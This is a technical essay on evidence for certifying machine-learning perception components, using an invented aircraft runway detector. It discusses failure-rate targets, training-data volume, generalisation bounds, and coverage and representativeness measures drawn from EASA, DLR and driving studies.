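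A second copy of the detector would be a poor monitor. Copies on separate computers protect against hardware faults, but they make the same mistake when given the same image. A different network is better, although it may share the first one's weaknesses if the developer trained both on the same recordings.

According to AVSI, an independent monitor needs a level of assurance that matches the consequences of failure in the function it guards. A fully separate monitor works only where ordinary aircraft sensors and software can check whether the component's output is safe. Such a monitor may be hard to build for tasks that hand-written rules handle poorly.

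The 99% figure needs its own evidence. If the detector just meets its target, the hypothetical developer's 10,000 recordings will contain about one dangerous error, and collecting 100 errors would take about a million landings. The developer could provoke errors by adding glare or blur to images, but would have to argue that the monitor responds to them as it would to natural errors.

The developer also needs a limit on false alarms. A monitor can catch nearly every dangerous error by rejecting a large share of correct outputs, but pilots would then abandon many safe landings and might start ignoring the warnings.

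### Deciding which errors are dangerous

If a detector finds no runway, the system can tell the pilot that guidance is unavailable, but if it confidently puts the runway in the wrong place, such as by marking a taxiway, the system may calculate a plausible but wrong position. The table in *Formal and Practical Elements* reflects a similar difference. It allows the aircraft to report an erroneous latitude only once in 10 million approaches, a limit 1,000 times stricter than the one for a missed runway.

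Failing to detect the runway can still be dangerous. A pilot who loses guidance three miles out has time to respond, but one who loses it just before touchdown in poor visibility may not. The danger of a position error also depends on distance, since being 20 metres to one side is easy to correct far out but could put a small aircraft off the runway at touchdown.

The hypothetical developer therefore needs a definition of failure that states how large an error must be, how long it must last and where on the approach it must occur. The developer should set this definition before testing, because it would be tempting afterwards to dismiss an inconvenient failure as harmless.

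An error rate averaged over all landings can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a tenth of landings have a low sun, and the detector makes a dangerous error in one in 1,000 of those and none of the others. Its average rate is one in 10,000, which meets the target, but the risk when landing into a low sun is ten times the average. The National Academies recommend much lower error rates for scenarios that could cause more severe harm. The developer could follow this advice by setting a separate limit for low-sun landings if the pilot is less likely to notice an error in them.

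### Images, landings, hours and miles

Developers commonly report accuracy per image, which is the wrong unit for the safety target. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 5% of images, and the system can tolerate a few misses but not ten in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the runway in a given run of ten images is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

Successive images of nearly the same scene are rarely independent. In the worst case, glare makes the detector miss every image in 5% of landings and none in the rest. It still misses 5% of images overall, but it now misses ten in a row in 5% of landings. If each such run of misses counts as a dangerous error, the rate of dangerous errors is 500 times the invented target.

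A detector that misses fewer images may not make landings safer. One that misses only 0.1% of images could miss every image in one landing out of 1,000, while the misses of a detector with a 5% miss rate could be far enough apart for software that tracks the runway between images to fill every gap. The developer has to test on whole approaches to learn how the misses cluster.

Clustering also affects how much evidence a test set provides. The test set in *Formal and Practical Elements* contains 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If a dirty lens or the position of the sun affected a whole flight, the number of independent trials would be closer to nine than to 3,488.

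A limit per flight hour suits equipment that works throughout a flight, but the runway detector works only during the approach, so a limit per landing is clearer. One misleading output per million landings would be one per three million hours for an aircraft that lands every three hours, but six per million hours for a training aircraft that lands every ten minutes, even though the risk at each landing is the same. The FAA applies the limit per flight when a failure can occur only in a particular phase, so that applicants can't lower the calculated risk by averaging it over hours of cruising.

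For cars, miles are easy to count, but a failure rate per mile gives a mile of empty motorway the same weight as a mile past a school. A pedestrian detector might need a limit on failures per encounter with a pedestrian. The developer could combine that limit with the number of encounters per mile to estimate the risk for the whole vehicle.

Converting between units can also change how strict a target looks. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the current US road fatality rate is about one death per 3.3 million hours. The European Union's indicative limit for automated vehicles, one death per ten million hours, is about three times stricter. At an average of 60 miles an hour, it would be about six times stricter, so anyone comparing the two figures has to state the speed.

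### A fixed rate or a human's record

A human benchmark is easy to explain and reflects the fact that people already accept some risk on the road. If an automated car is safer than the drivers it would replace, delaying its use until it meets a much stricter limit could lead to more deaths.

The human fatality rate, however, varies from year to year and depends on who counts the deaths. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* shows the US rate rising from 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.15 in 2015. In *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, estimated a rate of 1.12 for the same six months that NHTSA put at 1.02. The council includes deaths up to a year after a crash, while NHTSA includes only those within 30 days.

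The national average also covers drunk drivers, old cars and every kind of road. A taxi that drives only in a city in good weather should have to beat human drivers under those conditions, and the national average doesn't show how safely people drive in them. Even a fair comparison of total deaths could hide a change in who dies, for instance if the automated car killed fewer passengers but more cyclists.

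There is often no record of human performance to compare a component against. Accident statistics cover crashes, but nobody records how often a pilot briefly misjudges where the runway is and then corrects the error. A human benchmark is therefore more useful for the whole vehicle than for a component. An authority could use accident data to choose a tolerable rate, then fix it for the length of a certification project so that the target doesn't change with each year's statistics. The developer of the invented detector would still need to divide that rate among the parts of the system.

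## Deciding how much training data is enough

The developer of the hypothetical runway detector is allowed one dangerous error in 10,000 landings and happens to have recorded 10,000 landings. A landing used for training is a different kind of evidence from a landing used for testing, so the matching numbers don't mean the developer has enough training data. Public arguments about data volume often confuse these two uses.

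### Musk's mileage figures

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made the best-known claims about how much data is enough. In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), he expected worldwide regulatory approval of self-driving to require about 6 billion miles. This was his guess at how much evidence regulators would want after the software had already become far better than an average driver.

Musk's second figure, roughly 10 billion miles, is for the training data that safe unsupervised driving needs. He gave it in January 2026 in a discussion of NVIDIA's plans for self-driving cars, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk: 10 billion miles needed for safe Unsupervised FSD* gives his reason as reality's "super long tail of complexity".

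In spring 2026, Tesla's cars passed 10 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that needs a human to watch the road. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported a pace of about 29 million miles a day, which would bring the total to roughly 16 billion by early December. Carscoops noted that 3.7 billion of the first 10 billion miles were in cities, and that an unsupervised version still did not seem close.

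Tesla is still seeking EU-wide approval even for the supervised system. The Netherlands approved it first, and The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) counted seven more national approvals by October. Prior (2026) reports in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that Italy's support in November brought the number of supporting member states to 12 of 27, three short of the number Tesla needs. The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) says a vote may take place on 15 December.

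Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the mileage counted in the approvals so far. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. The News International also cites a Reuters investigation that found the evidence weaker than Tesla claims.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven far fewer than 10 billion road miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits large datasets, but also laser and radar sensors, detailed maps, simulation and a separate layer that checks every path the main system proposes. Waymo drives in cities it has mapped, so it isn't directly comparable with Tesla, but its example suggests that driverless operation doesn't always require 10 billion road miles.

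Ten billion test miles could be very good evidence about a self-driving car's safety. At the current US rate of about one death per 98 million miles, human drivers would have about 100 fatalities over that distance, enough for a useful comparison with one fixed version of the car. Tesla's total can't support that comparison, because a human was there to step in and Tesla kept updating the software. Miles used for training don't provide a failure rate at all.

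### What a learning curve predicts

A learning curve usually falls steeply at first and then flattens. Researchers often describe it with a power law and a floor:

error = floor + B / D^β

Here D is the amount of training data, B sets the scale, and β determines how quickly extra data reduces the error. If β is 0.4, ten times as much data cuts the part of the error above the floor by a factor of 2.5. A scaling law extends the same kind of relationship to model size and the computing power used for training.

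Driving models follow such curves fairly well. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models at Waymo to predict how road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Error on new data fell as a power law in computing power, and adding a minimum error to the formula improved the fit. When they adapted the models to steer a simulated car, the number of failed scenarios fell similarly.

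That second result is encouraging, but a scenario also counted as a failure if the car made far more or far less progress than the human driver. The curve therefore includes timid driving as well as collisions, so it is not a crash rate.

For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured the distance between the position each model predicted three seconds ahead and where the human driver went. They estimated that, starting from the largest dataset, reducing this error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3% about 29,000 and by 5% about 273,000. Their fitted curve levels off about 7% below the error already reached, so if the curve holds, no amount of similar data would reduce the error by 10%.

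A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192, so any fixed minimum would depend on which network the regulator had in mind. A curve fitted to the smaller datasets also underestimated the hours needed, predicting 4,793 for an error that took 8,192.

The NVIDIA models stopped improving much earlier when they had to drive. In two simulated motorway scenarios, the average distance a car travelled before leaving the drivable area stopped rising at around 1 km, after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to small mistakes that carry the car into positions absent from its training data. Baniodeh and colleagues found steadier gains with a different design and simulator, so the plateau doesn't apply to every system. Still, a developer can't assume that a falling prediction error means safer driving.

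The large perception study closest to the runway detector is also from Waymo. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists using up to 50 million examples. More data always helped, but by less and less. The best network beat earlier ones by the widest margin on cyclists, so scale doesn't help only with the easiest objects.

*M4World* (2026), a paper on generating driving video, reports that thousands of hours of new recordings each day keep improving perception in common cases, but that models still struggle with rare ones, such as a lorry carrying trees.

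The invented detector could have the same problem. Suppose some condition occurs once in 5,000 landings, and the detector fails in half of those landings. That condition alone would cause one dangerous error per 10,000 landings, which is the most the detector is allowed, but doubling the dataset would add only about two recordings of the condition.

### A guarantee from training volume alone

A learning curve is an extrapolation. Learning theory offers actual guarantees, and the simplest one takes only a few lines to derive.

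Call a network bad if its true error rate is above ε. If landings are independent, the chance that one particular bad network gets n of them all right is at most

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

Training chooses among many possible networks, and the developer doesn't know in advance which it will choose. Let |H| be the number of possibilities. The chance that at least one bad network gets every landing right is at most the sum of the separate chances:

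|H| × e^(−εn)

To keep this below a small probability δ, the developer needs

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If that holds and the trained detector makes no errors on its training landings, its true error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

A detector with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. For an error rate of one in 10,000, the formula gives about 220 billion independent landings, compared with the 10,000 the developer has.

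This number is lower than the two trillion landings from EASA's example formula, even though that formula was applied to a much less flexible model. It is lower because the model is assumed to fit the training data perfectly, so the required number grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The number is so large because the formula has to allow for the worst network that training could produce, including one that memorised every recording and learned nothing about runways. Ordinary training seldom produces such a network, but the formula cannot account for that.

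The same formula gives a much more useful answer if the developer finishes training before collecting new landings, because there is then only one network to consider. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which leaves ln(1/δ)/ε, or about 30,000 error-free landings at 95% confidence. Nearly all of the 220 billion came from using the same landings to choose the detector and to test it.

### Tighter bounds and EASA's experiments

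Compression bounds can reduce the required number of landings by replacing the full list of possible networks with the length of a description. If a coding scheme fixed before training can describe the finished detector in 100,000 bits, ln|H| drops from 22 million to about 69,000, and the required number of landings drops to about 700 million. This guarantee covers the compressed detector, so the developer would have to install that version.

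To use a PAC-Bayes bound, the developer starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible networks chosen before training. Training then shifts the probability towards networks that fit the data, and the further it shifts, the larger the penalty in the bound. A prior that already favours good networks therefore gives a tighter guarantee. The guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn at random from the final distribution.

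Under one standard version of the bound, even with zero penalty and no training errors, 10,000 independent landings would guarantee only that the error rate is at most about 1.2%, which is 120 times the invented target. Some versions give stronger guarantees when errors are very rare.

The larger problem is finding a good prior. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) point out that the tightest results for neural networks use part of the data to build the prior and the rest mostly to confirm that it was good. They found that the resulting guarantees are usually close to those the developer could have got by training on the first part and testing on the second, and they call the method "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

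PAC-Bayes bounds should be most attractive when data are scarce, because holding some back for testing then hurts training the most. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared them with test-set bounds on small artificial datasets and found that the best test-set bound was still tighter. The gap remains for larger problems. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as much weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

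EASA's *MLEAP Final report*, which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote for the agency in May 2024, covers a two-year project on approving machine learning. The team began with miniature models on small datasets, then tried some of these methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and reproducing the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones.

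For moderately sized networks, some bounds on the generalisation gap were precise enough to give confidence that test performance would persist, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The team also warns that a better value on some measures of network complexity can accompany worse generalisation.

This is encouraging for small networks, such as those that replace a lookup table, but less so for a detector that works on camera images. The accuracy targets were also much looser than the invented one. The damage detector was meant to reach 95% accuracy, and the team itself asks what that figure means if nobody has checked how the remaining 5%, the errors, are distributed. It recommends adding statistical tests, simulation and error analysis to the bounds.

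### What the raw count leaves out

All these formulas count independent examples, which are much scarcer than stored examples. Baniodeh and colleagues cut their 541 million training examples from about 60 million half-minute segments, which came from nearly 6 million drives. Each example lasts 16 seconds and starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one starts, so neighbouring examples share 14.5 seconds of traffic.

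Statisticians use an effective sample size to correct for this. For estimating an average error rate from landings with m images each, a common formula is

effective number = number of images / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ describes how similar the errors on images from one landing are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the hypothetical developer's camera takes 600 images per landing, the recordings contain six million images. With ρ at 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 20,000 independent images.

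Landings at the same airport also tend to resemble one another. If the 10,000 landings came from 20 airports, 500 at each, a correlation of only 0.05 between landings at the same airport would make them equivalent to fewer than 400 independent landings. The developer could keep collecting data at those airports for years and learn little about a new one.

Removing near-copies helps only up to a point. Li, Huang and colleagues took one example from each ten-second segment, but they still attribute part of the flattening in their curves to how repetitive driving is.

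They attribute the rest to labels. People labelled a small part of the data, and a program trained on that part labelled everything else. In one comparison, training first on the 50 million machine-labelled examples raised a detection score from 66.8 to 71.5. Adding 600,000 human-labelled segments raised it to 75.7. The human-labelled segments brought nearly as large a gain with about an eightieth of the data, which is a good reason not to count every example equally.

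Accurate labels matter even more in testing. If one label in 1,000 is wrong in the invented developer's recordings, 10,000 landings will contain about ten wrong labels and perhaps one dangerous error by the detector. To tell them apart, the developer would have to check by hand every case where the detector and the label disagree. Systematic labelling mistakes are worse because the detector will learn them and the test will count them as correct. This would happen if the labelling software always put the near end of a certain type of runway in the wrong place.

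Synthetic data can inflate the count further, but they can also improve a model. The *M4World* system generated new clips of lorries carrying trees from only a few real ones, and training on the new clips improved detection of such lorries without harming ordinary performance. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts existing videos to match a car's cameras. Its results depended on the source of the videos, because one collection contained many rare cases and another had few or none.

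The benefit of new images depends on what they add to the training data. If a developer renders each of 300 simulated landings in 100 kinds of weather, the resulting 30,000 files may well teach a detector something about weather, but they still contain only 300 flight paths.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a large number of independent, well-labelled examples doesn't fully determine what a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained copies of the same network on the same data and changed only random choices, such as the initial weights. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary held-out data but differed noticeably on harder tests, for example on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

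Two versions of the runway detector could differ in the same way. One might rely on the painted markings, and the other partly on the contrast between dark asphalt and green grass. Both could do equally well on the developer's recordings, but the second could do worse when a dry summer turns the grass pale.

More recent work on driving models supports the same conclusion, although it doesn't repeat the experiment with matched copies. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on increasing amounts of data and tested them in simulation. The models that imitated human drivers improved little after about 20,000 scenes. The team then removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier. The models did worse, which suggests they had been relying partly on vehicles that didn't matter.

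Jeon and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read the models' internal predictions of where nearby cars would go. With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant traffic, but in near-collisions they still picked out the dangerous vehicle too late. When the team corrected the internal prediction, the planned path usually became safer, so the late prediction probably contributed to the unsafe plans.

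An average score would have hidden this weakness. A developer who suspects a similar one can train several copies of the detector and compare them on deliberately difficult landings before choosing which to install. If the copies disagree, the training data do not determine how the detector should behave on such landings.

### Dividing the recordings

A developer can cite the volume of training data in a safety case to answer the objection that it trained on too little, provided a learning curve supports the claim. For example, it could train versions of the component on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 recorded landings and measure each version's error on the same held-out landings. If the error is still falling steeply at 8,000, more recordings are probably worth the money. If it has levelled off, a larger network, better labels or recordings of missing conditions would be a better use of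 the money.

The failure rate has to be estimated from landings that were not used to build the detector. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, developers typically hold back 10 to 35% of their data. If the hypothetical developer holds back 2,000 landings and the detector makes no dangerous error on them, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 670 at 95% confidence. Even if all 10,000 landings were used for testing, again with no dangerous error, the limit would only fall to about one in 3,300.

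Holding back 2,000 of 10,000 landings for testing raises the part of the error above the floor by about 9% on a learning curve with β = 0.4. This seems worthwhile, since without those landings the developer would have almost no evidence about the failure rate.

The developer also has to avoid using the test landings to choose a version. If 100 versions take the same test and the developer keeps one that passes, |H| is 100 again and the requirement rises from 30,000 error-free landings to about 76,000. The developer can keep the requirement at 30,000 by choosing a version with the validation set and running the final test once.

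Thirty thousand new landings would be enough for the target only if they matched the operational profile. If they all came from the same 20 airports in summer, they would provide little evidence that the component is safe at other airports in winter.

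## Measuring the diversity of contexts in the data

To measure how varied the recordings are, the developer first describes the operational design domain as a list of attributes, each with its possible values. The developer then labels every recording by those attributes, counts the values and combinations that are present, and adds data for those that are missing.

### Describing the domain

EASA asks for such a list but doesn't say how to draw it up. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, set out a procedure in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They tried it on a system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision.

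They start with a plain description of who will use the system and what happens in typical flights. They use this to list the conditions for the whole system under three headings: scenery (fixed features such as the type of airspace), environment (weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft involved). They mark each condition as included or excluded and give its range.

They then break the system down into functions, decide which functions need a learned component, and write a separate list for each component. The lists differ because each component receives only part of what the aircraft encounters. The network that gives vertical advice needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft, so the team replaced the absolute altitudes with that difference. For a runway detector, the same step would replace the runway's width and distance with its size in pixels. A fourth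 heading covers effects from other equipment, which for a camera would include a dirty lens.

The component's list also has a column for how often each value should occur. Werner and colleagues filled it in only for attributes with a single value, because they expect the other frequencies to depend on the data collected. If those frequencies are taken from the collected data, later checking the data against them would be circular. An assessor should therefore ask for frequencies from an independent source, such as airport weather records.

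The table also can't express conditions that depend on each other. It could list snow and 30°C as allowed values, but it couldn't rule out the two together. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the domain with probabilities instead, which could give such a combination a probability of zero.

### Counting combinations

Some labels take little work to produce. Software can calculate the sun's position from the time and place of a landing, but a person may have to look at the images to judge how worn the runway markings are.

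The usual count is combinatorial coverage, which *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset. With k attributes of v values each, the number of combinations is

C(k, t) × v^t

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes from k. Suppose the invented developer lists twelve attributes with four values each, and every combination is possible:

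| Attributes combined | Calculation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 66 × 4² | 1,056 |
| Three | 220 × 4³ | 14,080 |
| All twelve | 4¹² | 16,777,216 |

Each landing has a value for every attribute, so it covers 66 pairs of values and 220 triples but only one full combination. A few dozen well-chosen landings could cover every pair. Even if all 10,000 recorded landings were different, they would cover only 0.06% of the full combinations.

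Covering pairs is still useful. If the detector fails whenever the sun is low and the runway is wet, testing every pair will include that case whatever the other ten attributes are. Engineers have found faults in ordinary software this way. However, a neural network may fail only when several mild difficulties coincide, such as haze, worn paint and a slightly dirty lens, and covering every pair does not ensure that the data contain such a case.

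A pair also counts as covered after a single landing, which is very little evidence of how often the detector fails in those conditions. Ordinary flying may not include even one such landing. If two values each occur in 1% of landings, independently, then 10,000 landings will include an average of one landing with both, but there is a 37% chance of none.

There is some evidence that the measure helps in machine learning. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used it to select images of handwritten digits for test sets that stressed models and training sets that made them more robust. Digits are much simpler than runways, so the result may not carry over.

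*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes an extension that compares two datasets by counting the combinations that appear in one but not the other. The hypothetical developer could use it to compare the first recordings from a new airport with the training data. A large difference would be a reason to test the detector there before relying on it.

Labels that apply to a whole landing leave out events. Situation coverage instead counts the kinds of situation a component may have to handle, such as a vehicle crossing the runway or the sun coming out from behind a cloud halfway through the approach. Two landings in clear weather at midday have the same labels, but count as different situations if a vehicle crosses the runway in only one. This is closer to what matters for safety, but the developer has to decide where one situation ends and the next begins. Listing every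 driving situation is also impossible, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out, so testers have to settle for the essential ones.

### Filling the gaps

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, shows how much a missing condition can matter. Sahu and Carlan tested a stop-sign recognition network on a public collection of German traffic signs, and it missed 3.33% of the stop signs. The collection had no label for snow, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the network then missed 32.6%.

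The network therefore had a serious weakness that the original figure didn't show. But 32.6% isn't an estimate of how often the network would fail in real snow, because artificial snow may cause errors that real snow doesn't, or the reverse. Sahu and Carlan altered existing images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones, and they say that using synthetic data for testing needs more research.

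They also added a runtime monitor that rejects images producing unfamiliar activity inside the network. The network missed 7.9% of the signs in the snowy images that the monitor accepted. This is a large improvement, but a car would still have to operate without the network whenever the monitor rejected an image.

Sahu and Carlan note that a coverage tool may list a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow as missing, so the developer has to consider how likely each missing combination is and how hard it would be to record before deciding whether to fill the gap. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends collecting data with a setup as close as possible to the one used in operation. Phone photographs of snowy runways might fill the invented developer's empty boxes without showing what the aircraft's camera would see.

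### Measuring diversity inside the network

Labels record the differences that people notice between images. Another group of methods uses the network's features, the numbers it calculates internally from each image. If a test image's features are far from those of every training image, the image is probably unusual for that network. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes surprise coverage, which divides these distances into ranges and counts how many contain at least one test image.

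The advantage is that nobody has to list the attributes first. An airport surrounded by red soil might stand out even if the developer never thought of soil colour. But the distances reflect only what the network has learned to detect. If it doesn't detect a painted cross that marks a closed runway, images with and without the cross may have almost the same features, and the measure won't capture a difference that matters a great deal to a pilot.

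Neuron coverage, which dates from 2017, is the oldest of these measures. It is the share of a network's neurons, its small calculating units, whose output exceeds a set threshold for at least one test image. Like the structural coverage that testers use for hand-written code, it can be high while faults remain undetected. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour could still appear after that.

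The evidence that higher neuron coverage finds more faults is weak. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Harel and colleagues in which raising coverage sometimes produced less natural images and was even associated with finding fewer faults. *NPC* (2022) cites a separate finding that existing coverage measures did not rise with the variety of a network's outputs.

Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign study shows that the network can fail, but not how often it would fail on the road. When they altered images to trigger patterns of neuron activity missing from the test set, the network missed 98.33% of the signs. However, images altered in this way may look like nothing a camera would ever record.

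Researchers have since proposed many replacements. Some divide each neuron's output into ranges, and *NPC* follows the paths through the network that lead to a decision. It also explains that coarse measures of this kind miss some of the network's behaviour, while very fine ones need an enormous number of inputs.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called Neural Coverage, based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues found that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

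Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this by counting only tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues argue that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to find faults. A test set made up only of extreme cases may find many faults while leaving ordinary conditions untested. They recommend judging each measure by whether it helps to find faults, either real ones or ones researchers have inserted on purpose. Without such evidence, an authority would have little basis for setting a pass mark, though a developer can still use these measures to pick out strange images for a person to examine.

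### EASA's tests on three aviation tasks

The MLEAP project, which tested generalisation bounds for EASA, also tried ways of measuring completeness and representativeness. Its full report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, including the intended level of performance, the sampling method and the labelling. The team then applied the most promising measurement methods to its three tasks.

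Tests on numerical representations of air traffic control recordings gave no helpful results for speech transcription. Several of the methods compare how a network handles different classes of object, so they don't suit a system that produces a transcript.

For aircraft damage, the team measured neuron coverage on images of lightning strikes, and the results varied with the threshold. At 0.55, the first half of the network was mostly inactive, and at 0.85 only three groups of neurons in the last layer responded. The team recommends comparing several thresholds instead of choosing one. They took the overall pattern as a hint that the training and test images represented each other well. This is weak evidence about real use, because two sets drawn from the same collection will share its gaps.

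The team also tried measures based on distances and boundaries between classes in the network's features, and called the results inconclusive. It couldn't calculate some of these measures for lightning strikes, because the data contained only one class.

Simple checks were more informative on the collision-avoidance data, which are tables of numbers. They showed that the other aircraft's speed went down to zero, below the 30 feet per second that the team took as a realistic minimum. Other verdicts depended more on assumptions. The team judged the data on the drone's own speed inadequate because the data were skewed towards fast aircraft, but acknowledged that it didn't know what type of aircraft the system was for. It had also made up the rules for acceptable values to demonstrate the method.

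Ideally each factor the team had identified would have its own measure, but none of the methods isolated even some of the factors. A developer can't tell from a poor score alone whether the cause is careless labelling, biased sampling or a badly described domain. The team still found the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods, but it concluded that experts must interpret all of them and that no single method is enough.

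### When a complete dataset is unrepresentative

DLR's tests of collision-avoidance data in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* show that data can be largely complete without being representative. The researchers divided the difference in altitude between two aircraft into 100 bands and found data in about 90% of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the distribution they expected spread over 2,800 feet in each direction.

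They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the expected share of data in band x and Q(x) is the actual share. The result is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. For altitude it was 1.04, and the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The expected distribution was an expert assumption, so a developer could change the verdict by choosing another measure or another assumption.

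The chi-square test, which EASA suggests, was not useful with 1.97 million rows of data. It rejected even an attribute that matched its intended uniform distribution almost perfectly, because with so much data the test detects differences too small to matter.

The other two measures can also miss a shortage of rare conditions. Suppose a condition occurs in 1% of real landings, but only one of the invented developer's 10,000 recordings contains it, instead of about 100. If the developer sorts landings into just two groups, with and without the condition, the divergence is about 0.04 and Cramér's V is just under 0.1. Both count as "excellent" on the DLR scale. The DLR method also requires data in every band, but one landing satisfies that requirement. The method allows stricter limits for attributes that matter more to safety, and the developer would need them here.

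The MLEAP team thinks a network needs more training examples of rare conditions to learn them properly. However, EASA's *MLEAP* summary reports that two ways of correcting an imbalance in the collision-avoidance data did not clearly improve generalisation.

Extra examples of rare conditions in a test set distort the measured failure rate. The condition in the earlier example occurs in one in 5,000 landings and makes the invented detector fail in half of those landings. Suppose the developer tests the detector on 2,000 ordinary landings, with no errors, and on 500 landings in the rare condition, with 250 errors. The failure rate over all 2,500 landings is 10%, which is 1,000 times the target.

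The developer can correct this by weighting each condition according to the operational profile:

failure rate in use = Σ wᵢ × (fᵢ / nᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of real landings that take place in condition i, nᵢ is the number of test landings in that condition, and fᵢ is the number of dangerous errors among them. For the invented detector:

(0.9998 × 0/2,000) + (0.0002 × 250/500) = 0.0001

This equals the target of one dangerous error in 10,000 landings. Sahu and Carlan describe a similar approach by Zhao and colleagues, who divide the possible inputs into cells and combine the results for each cell with the operational profile.

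The weighted figure is an estimate. Two thousand ordinary landings without an error are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 670 at 95% confidence, and weighting hardly reduces that uncertainty because nearly all real landings are ordinary. The 500 difficult landings help measure how well the detector works in the rare condition, but they cannot make up for a shortage of ordinary ones.

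The weights can also be wrong. If the developer estimates how common the rare condition is only from its appearance in two of the 10,000 recordings, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from one in 41,000 landings to one in 1,400. The estimated failure rate would change in proportion. Years of weather records from the airports would give a much better weight, if weather stations record the condition.

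The formula also needs at least one test landing in every condition. If a condition has none, a cautious assessor could assume that the detector always fails there. The untested conditions would then have to make up no more than one in 10,000 landings in total, even if the detector were perfect everywhere else.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Sahu and Carlan's second study used a network that marks railway tracks in camera images. The test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to the images, a score for how well the areas the network marked matched the correct ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

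The absence of fog from the data had not lowered the coverage score, because the score counts only combinations of listed attributes and fog was not listed. The main weakness of coverage as a measure of diversity is that a developer can have data for every listed combination and still have none on a condition that makes the component fail.

Two capable teams can also produce very different lists. Werner and colleagues list 16 attributes for horizontal collision avoidance, while the MLEAP team listed six for the same function. The shorter list omits aircraft type, so a dataset could include or exclude helicopters without anyone noticing. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, which affects what advice the system should give.

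Werner and colleagues assume that any attribute missing from the system's list has no effect on the system, and say that developers must check this assumption. Their own list may be incomplete, and they set the pilot's reaction time to zero and assume perfect satellite positioning. These simplifications are reasonable for a demonstration, but data collected to match them would contain no slow pilots or position errors.

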